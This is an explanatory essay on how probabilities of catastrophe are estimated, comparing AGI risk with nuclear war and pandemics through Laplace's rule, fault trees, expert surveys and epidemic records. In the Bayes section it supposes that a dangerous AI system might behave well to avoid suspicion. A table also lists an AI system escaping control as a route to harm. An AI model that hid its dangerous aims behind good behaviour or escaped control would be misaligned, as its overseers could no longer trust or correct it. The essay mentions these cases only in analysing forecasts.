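# Estimating the probability of harm from undiscovered technologies and from known weapons

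## What is being compared, and what a probability can mean

People who study large-scale risks estimate the probability of very different kinds of disasters. Nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens exist, and physicists and biologists know a great deal about how they work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was an undiscovered technology when people began putting odds on it, because nobody knew how to build it. Yet people state the probabilities in the same form for all of these, as a percentage over a period of time.

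One claim might be that there is a 1 percent chance of nuclear war in the next year. Another might be that there is a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe in the next hundred years, where AI catastrophe means that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Both figures are invented for illustration. Whether these are the same kind of claim depends on what the percentages mean and on how many of the steps from invention to disaster each claim covers.

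### Counts, models and confidence

Philosophers disagree about what a probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates three concepts: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is in it, and a physical chance that exists whatever anyone thinks. A reader of risk estimates can start with the more practical question of whether a number came from a count of past cases, a model, or somebody's judgement.

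The easiest kind of probability to understand is a count. In finite frequentism, the probability of an attribute within a set of cases is the share of those cases that have it. If 3 houses in every 1,000 burn in a year, the yearly probability of fire is 0.3 percent. This definition causes problems when there are few cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a coin tossed exactly once shows heads with a frequency of 0 or 1 whatever its bias, and a coin never tossed has no frequency. Richard von Mises, who built a stricter frequency theory on infinite sequences, accepted that the "probability of death" of a single person had no meaning. On his view, neither opening claim is a probability. Counting past cases gives zero for both, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war and AI has not ended human control, but few people would use zero as their estimate for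 the next hundred years.

A model can give a probability for an event even when no one has counted how often it happens. A perfect die has a one in six chance of showing a six because it is symmetrical, and the economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, thought it "merely ridiculous" to throw it a few hundred thousand times to find out. Physics gives a radium atom a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, even if no one has watched that atom. We can trust the figure because the theory behind it has passed tests on a great many other atoms. A model of how a diplomatic crisis becomes a nuclear war, or of how an AI system escapes control, can have the same mathematical form without having passed such tests.

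Where there are neither counts nor tested models, the number is a *degree of belief*, which is how confident a person is in a claim, as shown by the odds at which they would bet on it. Someone whose degree of belief in rain tomorrow is 0.3 considers 30 pence a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. One argument for setting prices that obey the rules of probability is that a bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit against anyone whose prices break them. Betting is a poor way to measure belief in some disasters, because the winner would be unable to collect. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Some philosophers therefore define degree of belief by the price a person considers fair, without requiring that the person would actually bet.

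A degree of belief is a fact about the person who holds it. On the most permissive version of the theory, people need only obey the probability rules and revise their beliefs consistently, so one person may hold 0.01 and another 0.5 for the same disaster without either being mistaken. People who publish a figure for AI catastrophe usually make the stronger claim that the evidence supports roughly that figure, much as the evidence in a murder inquiry may point more strongly at one suspect than at another, whatever the detectives think. Some philosophers hold that a body of evidence fixes exactly one rational degree of belief, while others doubt that evidence by itself supports any particular number. Much of the disagreement over odds for unbuilt technologies is about how far forecasters may go beyond reporting their own confidence.

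### Where the numbers give out

Knight used *risk* for uncertainty that people can measure and *uncertainty* for the kind they can't. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so he can treat the loss as a fixed cost like labour or materials. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory may calculate carefully, but his situation is so nearly unique that he has no group of similar cases from which to take a distribution. Economists now call this *Knightian uncertainty*.

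Knight called it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct, but he did not rule out putting numbers on unique events. He observed that the manufacturer forms a fraction anyway and acts on it, and that in a single isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the fraction is based on a measurement. He also saw no sharp boundary between unique events and others, because nothing is absolutely unique and anyone can assemble a class of similar cases "if the bars are let down".

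For Knight, measuring probabilities is useful because it makes pooling possible. An insurer with thousands of houses can treat fires as a predictable expense. Knight found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any single measurable case as wholly isolated, except when a decision stakes a whole fortune or a life. Human extinction falls under that exception because, even if its probability were measured perfectly, there would be no other cases to balance the loss. Turning uncertainty into measurable risk is therefore less useful here than it is to an insurer.

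The British economist John Maynard Keynes held that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that for some pairs of probabilities nobody can say which is larger. One of his illustrations was a 1911 court case, *Chaplin v. Hicks*. A newspaper had run a beauty contest in which 50 finalists competed for 12 prizes, and one finalist sued because she had not had a reasonable opportunity to attend the last round of selection. The jury assessed her loss at £100. The obvious starting estimate of her chance was 12 in 50, but she had come top of the vote in her district, which made her chance better than that of finalists who had not, and the result also depended on the personal taste of the man choosing the winners. Keynes thought the evidence did not determine how much better her chance was.

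In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) ranked the things people forecast by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. The prospect of a European war and the "obsolescence of a new invention" are fully uncertain in his sense. He wrote of these that "We simply do not know", though the need to act compels people to behave as if they had done the calculation. Because his examples include war as well as inventions, a follower of Keynes will therefore not accept that the risk from known weapons is measurable merely because their physics is understood.

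Frank Ramsey (1922), the Cambridge philosopher whose later work shaped the degree-of-belief view, compared Keynes to a surveyor who comes to a mountain hidden in mist and assigns it a "non-numerical height" because he cannot see whether it is taller than the others. The comparison assumes that an unknown probability already has a numerical value, as the mountain already has a height. Keynes could reply that a probability is a relation between a claim and a given body of evidence, so climbing through the mist brings new evidence and therefore a new probability, rather than uncovering the old one. Ramsey's comparison has more force against someone who refuses to state a degree of belief, because if he had to choose between two bets, his choice would show at least roughly how strongly he believes the claim.

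The parties to a decision face *deep uncertainty* when they do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. For example, when governments negotiate how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions, each delegation may bring a model that turns emissions into damages and exact figures for every input. The delegations are still deeply uncertain as a group because they have no shared reason to prefer one set. Analysts associated with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, have developed methods for choosing policies in this situation.

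All of this concerns possibilities that somebody has thought of. *Unawareness* means not having thought of a possibility at all. An engineer listing the dangers to a city in 1850 could be unsure about fire, flood and cholera, but he could not even be unsure about a nuclear explosion, because nobody had thought of one. Knight allowed for such cases in passing when he mentioned occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. People have named AGI and argued about it for years, so it is not itself a case of unawareness, but particular ways of building it, or ways for it to go wrong, may well be.

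### Starting points and revisions

A forecaster who wants a number usually begins with a *base rate*, which is how often an event has occurred within a *reference class*, a chosen set of past cases. The base rate can change greatly with the class chosen. In *Chaplin v. Hicks*, the defendant's counsel wanted the court to value the plaintiff's chance as it stood when the contest opened, with about 6,000 entrants for twelve prizes, or about 1 chance in 500. The court rightly valued her chance as one of 50 finalists, about 1 in 4, because she had already reached that stage.

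Often there is no obvious way to choose the reference class. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man estimating his probability of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of males, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the survival rate presumably differs across most of these. He also belongs to a class made up of himself, the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and a sandcastle in California. Half of its members are under seven feet tall, but nobody would infer his height from that. A class is useful only if there is some reason to expect its members to behave alike. For AI catastrophe, one person might count new technologies in general, all of which humanity has survived, and another might count the occasions when a more capable species displaced a less capable one. Both can do the arithmetic correctly and get very different probabilities.

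Evidence then moves the starting figure. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how it should do so, is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence. The probability of H given E is P(H and E) divided by P(E), and the probability of not-H given E is P(not-H and E) divided by P(E). Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves:

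P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The last bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a gambler thinks a die is either fair or loaded to show a six half the time, and puts the odds that it is loaded at 1 to 99. A six is three times as probable with the loaded die (1/2 against 1/6), so each six multiplies the odds by 3. Five sixes in a row multiply them by 3⁵ = 243, giving odds of 243 to 99, or a probability of 71 percent. Each throw that is not a six multiplies the odds by 0.6, so three of those bring the probability back down to about 35 percent.

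The gambler can do this because each hypothesis about the die fixes how probable a six is. Hypotheses about an unbuilt technology seldom fix how probable the evidence is. If an AI system behaves well for a year, one observer may judge this much more probable if such systems are safe than if they are dangerous. Another may judge it about equally probable either way, because a dangerous system would also have reason to behave well. Both likelihood ratios are compatible with Bayes' rule, but only the first observer will become much more confident that such systems are safe.

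### Keeping score

Counting outcomes can show whether a forecaster's degrees of belief deserve attention. Forecasters are well *calibrated* if about 70 percent of the events to which they give a 70 percent probability happen, and likewise at other levels. Ramsey gave the example of a person who habitually judges yellow toadstools unwholesome. That person's best degree of belief that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are.

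Calibration alone is a weak test, because someone who forecasts the long-run rate of rain every day is well calibrated but gives little help in choosing a dry day. Scoring rules also reward forecasts that separate the wet days from the dry ones. For a single yes-or-no event with stated probability p, the *Brier score* is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. The *logarithmic score* is −ln p if it happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Lower is better for both scores.

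| Forecast | Brier, event does not happen | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 10 percent | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Under either rule, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone whose degree of belief is q expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² for stating p, which is smallest when p equals q. The rules differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who states zero for something that then happens receives a Brier penalty of 1 but an infinite logarithmic penalty.

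Knight himself noticed a way round his difficulty. Instead of grouping similar events, one can group the same person's judgements about all sorts of events and score how often that person is right. He added that such a record applies to a "more or less defined field of prediction", and skill at forecasting next year's elections may not carry over to technologies that do not exist. Extinction is harder still to score, because nobody would be left to score a forecast of it that came true. Forecasts can be scored only if extinction does not happen, and in that case the lowest probability always gets the best score.

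### Three factors in any technological risk

An estimate of harm from a technology contains three probabilities, which multiply:

P(harm by a date) = P(the technology exists by that date) × P(a dangerous event, given that it exists) × P(the harm, given such an event)

The product is exact if only that kind of event can cause the harm and only that technology can cause the event. The second factor also depends on when the technology arrives. Over a century, a technology that arrives in ten years leaves ninety years for something to go wrong, and a later arrival leaves less time, so a careful estimate averages over the possible arrival dates, weighted by their probabilities.

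| Technology | Exists by the date | Dangerous event, given existence | Harm, given the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | Uncertain: nuclear war | Uncertain: how many people die |
| Known pathogens | 1 | Uncertain: an outbreak, accident or attack | Uncertain: how far it spreads and how many die |
| AGI | Uncertain, and dependent on the definition of AGI | Uncertain: a system escapes control, or someone uses it for mass harm | Uncertain: extinction or permanent loss of human control |

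The two opening claims cover different parts of this chain. The nuclear claim covers only the event, a war, and not how many people it would kill. The AI claim covers all three factors. The claims also cover different periods. A chance of 1 percent a year, if it stayed constant and each year were independent of the others, would come to 63 percent over a hundred years, so the 1 percent can't be compared directly with the 10 percent.

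The missing first factor can matter less to the arithmetic than the second. If someone gives AGI an even chance of existing by some date and holds the other two factors fixed, learning that it will certainly exist only doubles the product. Raising the second factor from 0.002 to 0.2 multiplies the product by a hundred. But non-existence also weakens the evidence for the later factors. Investigators can inspect a warhead, count laboratory infections and read the records of false alarms. Before a technology exists, they have to infer its dangerous events and their consequences from a design that nobody has seen.

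## Nuclear war: a known weapon without a known probability

Nuclear war should be the easiest case for calculating the risk from an existing weapon. Physicists have understood nuclear explosions since the 1940s, and governments have tested many nuclear weapons. The US Congress ordered a National Academies study of how to analyse the risk. The study's first report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), concluded that analysts know a great deal about the immediate deaths and injuries an explosion causes. The National Academies committee put the world's stockpile at some 13,000 weapons, about 90 percent of them American or Russian. Analysts can calculate missile flight times from ballistics, and an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target.

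Physics is less useful for predicting the wider effects of a nuclear war than for predicting the explosions themselves. The committee listed fires, damage to modern cities, electromagnetic pulses and nuclear winter among the effects that scientists don't yet understand well or can't easily quantify, so the number of deaths in a war is uncertain. The probability of a war can't be worked out from the design of a warhead, because it depends on what leaders want, what they believe about each other, and whether the people and machines that warn them of an attack are right.

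### Counting the quiet years

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so a plain count of the years since then gives a yearly probability of zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to get a more believable figure from a record in which the event has never happened. Suppose that nuclear use has the same unknown probability p every year, independently of other years, and that before looking at the record we treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule makes the updated density of p proportional to this, and because the area under (1 − p)ⁿ from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1), the density is:

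f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

The probability of nuclear use next year is the average value of p under this density. Writing p as 1 − (1 − p) makes the integral easy:

∫ p f(p) dp = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)

This is *Laplace's rule of succession* for an event that has not happened yet. If an event has happened s times in n years, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for the next year. After 81 years without use, that is 1/83, or about 1.2 percent. The same density gives a 55 percent chance of at least one use in the next hundred years. Compounding 1.2 percent for a century would give 70 percent, which is higher because it ignores that each further year without use would lower the annual estimate.

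Treating all values of p as equally likely is an odd starting belief, because it implies a 50 percent chance of nuclear use in any given year. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a starting density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which puts more weight on values close to 0 and 1. After n quiet years it gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1), which is about 0.6 percent for n = 81. Someone could also start from 1 in 1,000 and hold that belief as firmly as if they had already seen 998 quiet years. The 81 actual years would then lower their estimate only to 1 in 1,081.

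The answer also depends on the year the count starts. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, by which time both superpowers had large arsenals. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) assumes that the American and Russian warning systems have worked in much the same way since about 1975. Others might start the count at the end of the Soviet Union.

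| Start of the count | Quiet years to 2026 | Laplace's rule, per year | Jeffreys's prior, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 81 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1955 | 71 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 1975 | 51 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 1991 | 35 | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Leaving out the Cold War because the world has become safer since then raises the estimate, as fewer years without a nuclear attack remain. Including 1945, as one year with a nuclear attack out of 82, gives 2/84, or 2.4 percent.

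These adjustments matter because the record is only weak evidence for choosing among the yearly probabilities people argue about. If the yearly probability were 10 percent, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be about 1 in 5,000, so the record is strong evidence against that value. At 1 percent the chance is 44 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 92 percent. The likelihood ratio between these two values is only about 2, so someone who thought them equally plausible in 1945 should still take both seriously.

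The risk also varies from year to year. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 percent of the total risk between 1955 and 2021. He still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come. The years without nuclear war may also make the world look safer than it was, because people can look back on those years only if they survived them.

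### Multiplying the steps to war

A *near miss* is an event that could have led to the feared outcome but did not. Engineers use near misses to estimate the probability of accidents that have not happened yet, and Hellman illustrates this with Concorde. Before July 2000 no one had died in a crash of the supersonic airliner, so by that measure it was the safest aircraft in service. Then a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. The fleet had made so few flights that this one crash made Concorde the most dangerous aircraft by the same measure. Concorde tyres had already been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of subsonic airliners, and more than 10 percent of the failures had pierced a tank. An analyst who studied the tyre failures and punctured tanks could have seen the danger before anyone died.

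In 2008 Hellman applied the method to one possible cause of nuclear war, a crisis over Cuba. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students, goes through the estimate:

1. He counted three events in 50 years that might have started a Cuban crisis: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to restore a naval blockade of Cuba, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Three in 50 years is 6 percent a year.
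2. One of the three led to a crisis, so he gave this step a probability of one third. That makes 2 percent a year for a crisis.
3. He gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in such a crisis.
4. The last step is the chance that this first use would grow into a full-scale war.

Hellman estimated the probability of full-scale war at 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, which implies that he also put the last step at 10 to 50 percent. He called the result a lower bound because he left out every cause except Cuba. It is a lower bound only if his figures for Cuba are not too high.

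The product of the first two steps depends only on the single crisis in 50 years. Hellman found three possible triggers in that time, one of which led to a crisis, so he multiplied three fiftieths by one third and got one fiftieth. If he had found ten triggers, he would have multiplied ten fiftieths by one tenth and got the same result. He later merged the two steps, reasoning that fewer parameters leave less room for error or unconscious bias.

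For the third step, Hellman had only the opinions of people involved in the crisis. Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1 in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman gave less weight to Bundy and Dillon because they did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a fair reason to discount Bundy's figure, but Kennedy did not know about the torpedoes either. Hellman also acknowledges that none of these statements is specifically about the first use of a nuclear weapon.

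The estimate depends mostly on whether one uses Kennedy's odds or Bundy's. With one such crisis in 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply an annual probability of 0.5 to 0.8 percent, and Bundy's imply 0.015 percent. The two men took part in the same meetings, yet their figures differ by a factor of at least 33.

Hellman's later estimate does not use the separate steps. He considers 10 percent a year too high, because the world had gone 66 years under deterrence without a nuclear attack. He considers 0.1 percent too low, because it would allow about a thousand years before disaster became likely. At the past rate, that period would include about fifteen crises like the Cuban one, and he thinks at least one of them would probably go nuclear. He therefore settles on roughly 1 percent, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent. Someone who accepts Bundy's 1 in 100 would give the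 world an 86 percent chance of getting through all fifteen crises, and so would have no reason to accept Hellman's lower limit.

The estimate also changes with current events. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing it every year. With one bullet in six chambers, the annual risk would rise from about 1 percent to about 17 percent.

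### Launching on a false alarm

Barrett and colleagues studied *inadvertent* war, in which American or Russian leaders wrongly conclude that they are under attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that works back from the disaster to the combinations of events that could produce it. The analyst adds the yearly rates of events that could each lead to disaster on their own. If an event leads to disaster only under certain other conditions, the analyst multiplies its rate by the probability of each condition. If x is the total yearly rate, the probability of at least one mistaken launch in a year is 1 − e⁻ˣ.

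The American warning system has three levels of alarm. If one type of sensor, such as a satellite, detects a possible attack, officers hold a first conference. If a second type, such as radar, confirms the signal, they hold another. The third conference brings in the president, who may have from half an hour to almost no time to decide, depending on where the missile seems to come from. Barrett and colleagues combined these alarms with the chance of a crisis, because leaders who already expect an attack are more likely to believe a warning.

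| Main input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6 percent a year, most likely 2 percent | Hellman's count of crises and possible crises |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| First-level false alarms | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–1983 |
| Second-level false alarms | None or two a year | The same records |
| Leaders launch at the third level | A range of probabilities from the same density as Laplace's rule | No such launch has happened |

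Barrett and colleagues used a computer to draw values for the inputs 10,000 times and calculate the yearly probability for each draw. The mean was 2 percent and the median 0.9 percent, with 90 percent of the results between 0.02 and 7 percent. They also ran the model assuming that leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis. The mean fell to 1 percent, the median to 0.3 percent, and the low end of the 90 percent range to 0.001 percent.

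Much of this width comes from steps with almost no known cases. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one alarm that had made a leader consider an immediate nuclear response. In 1995 Russian radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the Russian leadership decided not to launch. If that were the whole record, Laplace's rule would give a one in three chance of a launch the next time. Few people would accept this as a description of how presidents behave. With so little data, much of the estimated probability can come from the formula.

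The data on alarms are also old, because the American command responsible for them stopped publishing false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues had to assume that the rates had stayed about the same since then and that the Soviet and Russian systems behaved like the American one. They thought some of their inputs were probably too high, but that leaving out some routes would make the total too low. They advised readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to any single output.

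Their median is close to Hellman's 1 percent, but this is weaker support than it looks because they took their crisis rate from Hellman. Their figure also covers only one cause of nuclear war, while Hellman's covers all of them.

### Do near misses make war look more or less likely?

Hellman compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss that has so far always landed tails, meaning peace. We learn more about the danger from a coin that wobbled on its edge before falling than from one that dropped flat. By this reasoning, the Cuban crisis is evidence of high risk even though it ended peacefully. On 27 October 1962, during the crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him down. Hellman estimates that the incident had about a 25 percent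 chance of ending with a nuclear weapon fired at sea. His reason is that one of the two officers wanted to use the weapon.

The same incident is also evidence that a safeguard worked. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, any second-level alarm could lead to war, but each one that goes no further lowers the estimated probability that the next will reach the leadership. When they assumed fewer false alarms in the past, they also had fewer examples of alarms that had stopped, so this estimated probability was higher. The estimated risk of war therefore fell proportionally less than the number of alarms.

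Whether a near miss should raise or lower someone's estimate depends on what they believed before. In 1995, a false alarm reached the Russian president, and he did not launch. This should have made people more worried if they had thought no false alarm could get that far, but less worried if they had expected such alarms and thought presidents would usually launch. A count of near misses mixes these two lessons. In a Johns Hopkins study of nuclear risk, Bennett argues for close case studies instead, since they can show how each crisis came near to nuclear use and do not need a large number of cases.

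A list of near misses may also leave out the failures that matter most. Analysts at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US military, used errors and incidents from the Cuban missile crisis to examine deterrence as a complex system. They conclude that such a system can fail as a whole without an obvious failure in any one part. If they are right, multiplying the failure rates of the parts could miss some ways for a nuclear war to start, even with good data on each part.

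### Asking experts

When data and models are insufficient, analysts ask experts. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published in June 2005, the American senator Richard Lugar (2005) asked specialists in national security and nuclear proliferation for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within five and within ten years. The median answers of 79 experts were 10 and 20 percent. The average answer for ten years was 29 percent, which the Acronym Institute reported under the headline *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005). The average can be this much higher than the median when a minority of experts give very high probabilities.

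Most respondents (79 percent) expected any attack to come from terrorists rather than a government. Barrett and colleagues, who used the survey to model nuclear terrorism, suspected that its design had pushed the answers up. People who have to choose from a scale of 0 to 100 percent tend to spread their answers along it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) re-examined the survey and found many answers between 50 and 59 percent, which some respondents may have chosen to mean "I don't know". No nuclear attack took place in the ten years, but that does little to discredit the median respondent, who had put the chance of no attack at 80 percent.

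The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network ran the largest survey so far, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). They questioned 110 nuclear experts and 41 *superforecasters*, people with very good records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that by 2045 one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert answered 5 percent, the median superforecaster 1 percent, and the median member of a separate public sample 10 percent. The median participant across the expert and superforecaster groups spent nine hours on the survey's two questionnaires. Superforecasters had also given lower probabilities than experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament two years earlier.

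Williams and colleagues also list earlier surveys, including one from 1997 in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 11 experts about the use of nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years. The last column below shows each median spread evenly over its period.

| Survey and group | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 11 experts | Use in combat within 50 years | 29% | 0.7% |
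| Lugar, 79 experts | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Williams and colleagues, 110 experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, 41 superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

The falling figures don't show growing optimism, because the events they cover are too different. A terrorist bomb in one city would have counted in Lugar's survey but might kill far fewer than 10 million people. Laplace's rule gives about a 19 percent chance of some nuclear use in war between now and 2045. This fits the experts' 5 percent if roughly one use in four would lead to more than 10 million deaths. The superforecasters must either expect escalation to be much rarer than that or put less weight on the rule. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a newer pilot study in which forecasters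 and experts answer separate questions about nuclear use and about escalation after it.

Nobody knows whether the experts or the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within one to six months, while their question covers two decades. To check accuracy earlier, they asked participants to predict the median expert's answer, a method that has worked well in other studies. But a participant could predict that answer perfectly even if the median expert was badly wrong about the risk. They also had few participants from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East, although several of the conflicts they considered would start there.

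Some of the other forecasts can be checked sooner. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe. The median expert also gave a 5 percent chance of fighting between Russia and NATO, and thought it would triple the risk. Once one of these events happens or its deadline passes, people can see who forecast it well, but the outcome won't show whether the estimated increase in risk was correct.

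### The National Academies' verdict

The National Academies committee did not make its own estimate of the probability of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. It found "little direct evidence" for an empirical estimate, and noted that even the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki provide little information about a conflict with modern weapons. Analysts often have only expert opinion to rely on, and it reflects the experts' biases. The committee doubted that a single figure for the overall risk would clearly help policy makers, because the figure would be so uncertain and policy makers differ in how willing they are to take risks.

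It concluded that analysts had better prospects with smaller questions. An analyst can estimate the probability that a detector at a border crossing will pick up a given level of radiation, or compare how much two designs would reduce the risk of sabotage at a nuclear facility. The second report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), recommends Bayesian methods where statistics are scarce. Analysts should break a scenario into conditional probabilities, which account for how one event changes the odds of the next, and estimate them using expert opinion and similar situations. The report also warns that each added detail makes a scenario less probable, so an analyst who describes a few wars very precisely may miss most of the risk.

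RAND analysts reported in 2016 that the United States appeared to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The agencies that briefed the committee on nuclear war for its second report relied largely on intelligence assessments and war games. In *Framing the Questions*, James Scouras finds that published estimates of the risk "differ widely". He thinks it is more realistic to ask whether studying the problem can improve policy than to expect a precise probability.

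### What knowledge of the weapon does provide

Analysts who know how a weapon works, who controls it and how those people receive warnings can list ways a war could start. The National Academies committee grouped these ways into seven classes and said there could be others. Real incidents fit at least five of the seven.

| Route | How a war would start | Incident | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
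| Misinformed | Leaders believe a false warning | A Norwegian research rocket resembles a missile, 1995 | Russian leaders decide not to launch |
| Unauthorized | Someone fires without permission | A Soviet submarine captain reportedly orders a nuclear torpedo armed, 1962 | Another officer talks him down |
| Accidental | Equipment fails | A malfunction during maintenance sends an Indian missile into Pakistan, 2022 | Pakistan does not retaliate |
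| Escalatory | A smaller conflict grows | An American general orders action that could lead to fighting with Russian troops in Kosovo, 1999 | A British general refuses |
| Preemptive | One side expects an attack and strikes first | Fidel Castro urges the Soviet Union to strike the United States, 1962 | The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev does not |

The other two classes are preventive war, to stop a rival from growing stronger, and catalytic war, in which a third party draws two nuclear powers into fighting.

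A list like this lets people compare remedies even if they disagree about the total risk. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, the median yearly probability of inadvertent war falls from 0.9 to 0.3 percent if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time to identify a false alarm. Keeping each country's forces off alert half the time lowers it only to 0.5 percent. Someone who thinks all three figures are ten times too high could still prefer moving the submarines.

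People can also agree in advance on what would count as the event. An expert who gives 5 percent and a superforecaster who gives 1 percent have answered the same question about 10 million deaths, and they could usually agree easily on whether the event had happened. Agreeing would be harder if the explosions killed fewer than 10 million people and a famine followed, because they would then have to decide how many of the famine deaths the weapons had caused.

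## Known pathogens: estimates from outbreak and accident records

Unlike analysts of nuclear war, analysts of infectious disease have a long record of events of the same kind as the one they fear. New epidemics break out in most years, and most are small. Laboratory workers sometimes infect themselves by accident, and most of them don't infect anyone else. Analysts can therefore start from hundreds of small events, but they still have to estimate how many of these occur for each catastrophe.

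### From small epidemics to large ones

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They measured each epidemic's *intensity*, the number of deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's length in years. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 32 million people, an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. They had death counts for only 182 of the epidemics, and judged from historical accounts that the others were small.

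They then fitted a curve for the probability H(i) that an epidemic exceeds intensity i:

H(i) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−0.71)

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics above an intensity of 0.001, where the curve begins. At high intensities, each tenfold increase in intensity cuts the probability to about a fifth, so very large epidemics are rare but not extremely rare.

Putting 5.7 into the formula gives 0.0035, so about 1 epidemic in 285 would be at least as intense as the 1918 influenza. If n epidemics start in a year, the probability that at least one is this intense is 1 − (1 − 0.0035)ⁿ. Marani and colleagues averaged this probability over the number of epidemics that started each year. Around 1918 the result was 1.1 percent a year. For 2000 to 2019, when fewer epidemics started, it was 0.25 percent, or once in 400 years on average. An epidemic as intense as Covid-19 would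 occur about once in 59 years.

The 95 percent range around the 400 years is narrow, from 332 to 489. Marani and colleagues got their ranges by changing each recorded intensity at random by up to 50 percent and repeating the calculation. This allows for inaccurate historical records, but not for the curve having the wrong shape or modern epidemics following a different one. They fitted the curve without data from after 1945, because vaccines and treatments had begun to end epidemics early. Their estimate therefore combines the present frequency of epidemics with the severity of epidemics before modern medicine. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), from a research project at the University of Leeds, similarly criticizes a commercial model of epidemic risk for using age patterns of death from before antibiotics.

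The frequency of epidemics is also uncertain. It varied ninefold over the period, and Marani and colleagues cite evidence that new diseases have been emerging faster as people change the environment. If the rate tripled, an epidemic like that of 1918 would come once every 127 years instead of once every 400.

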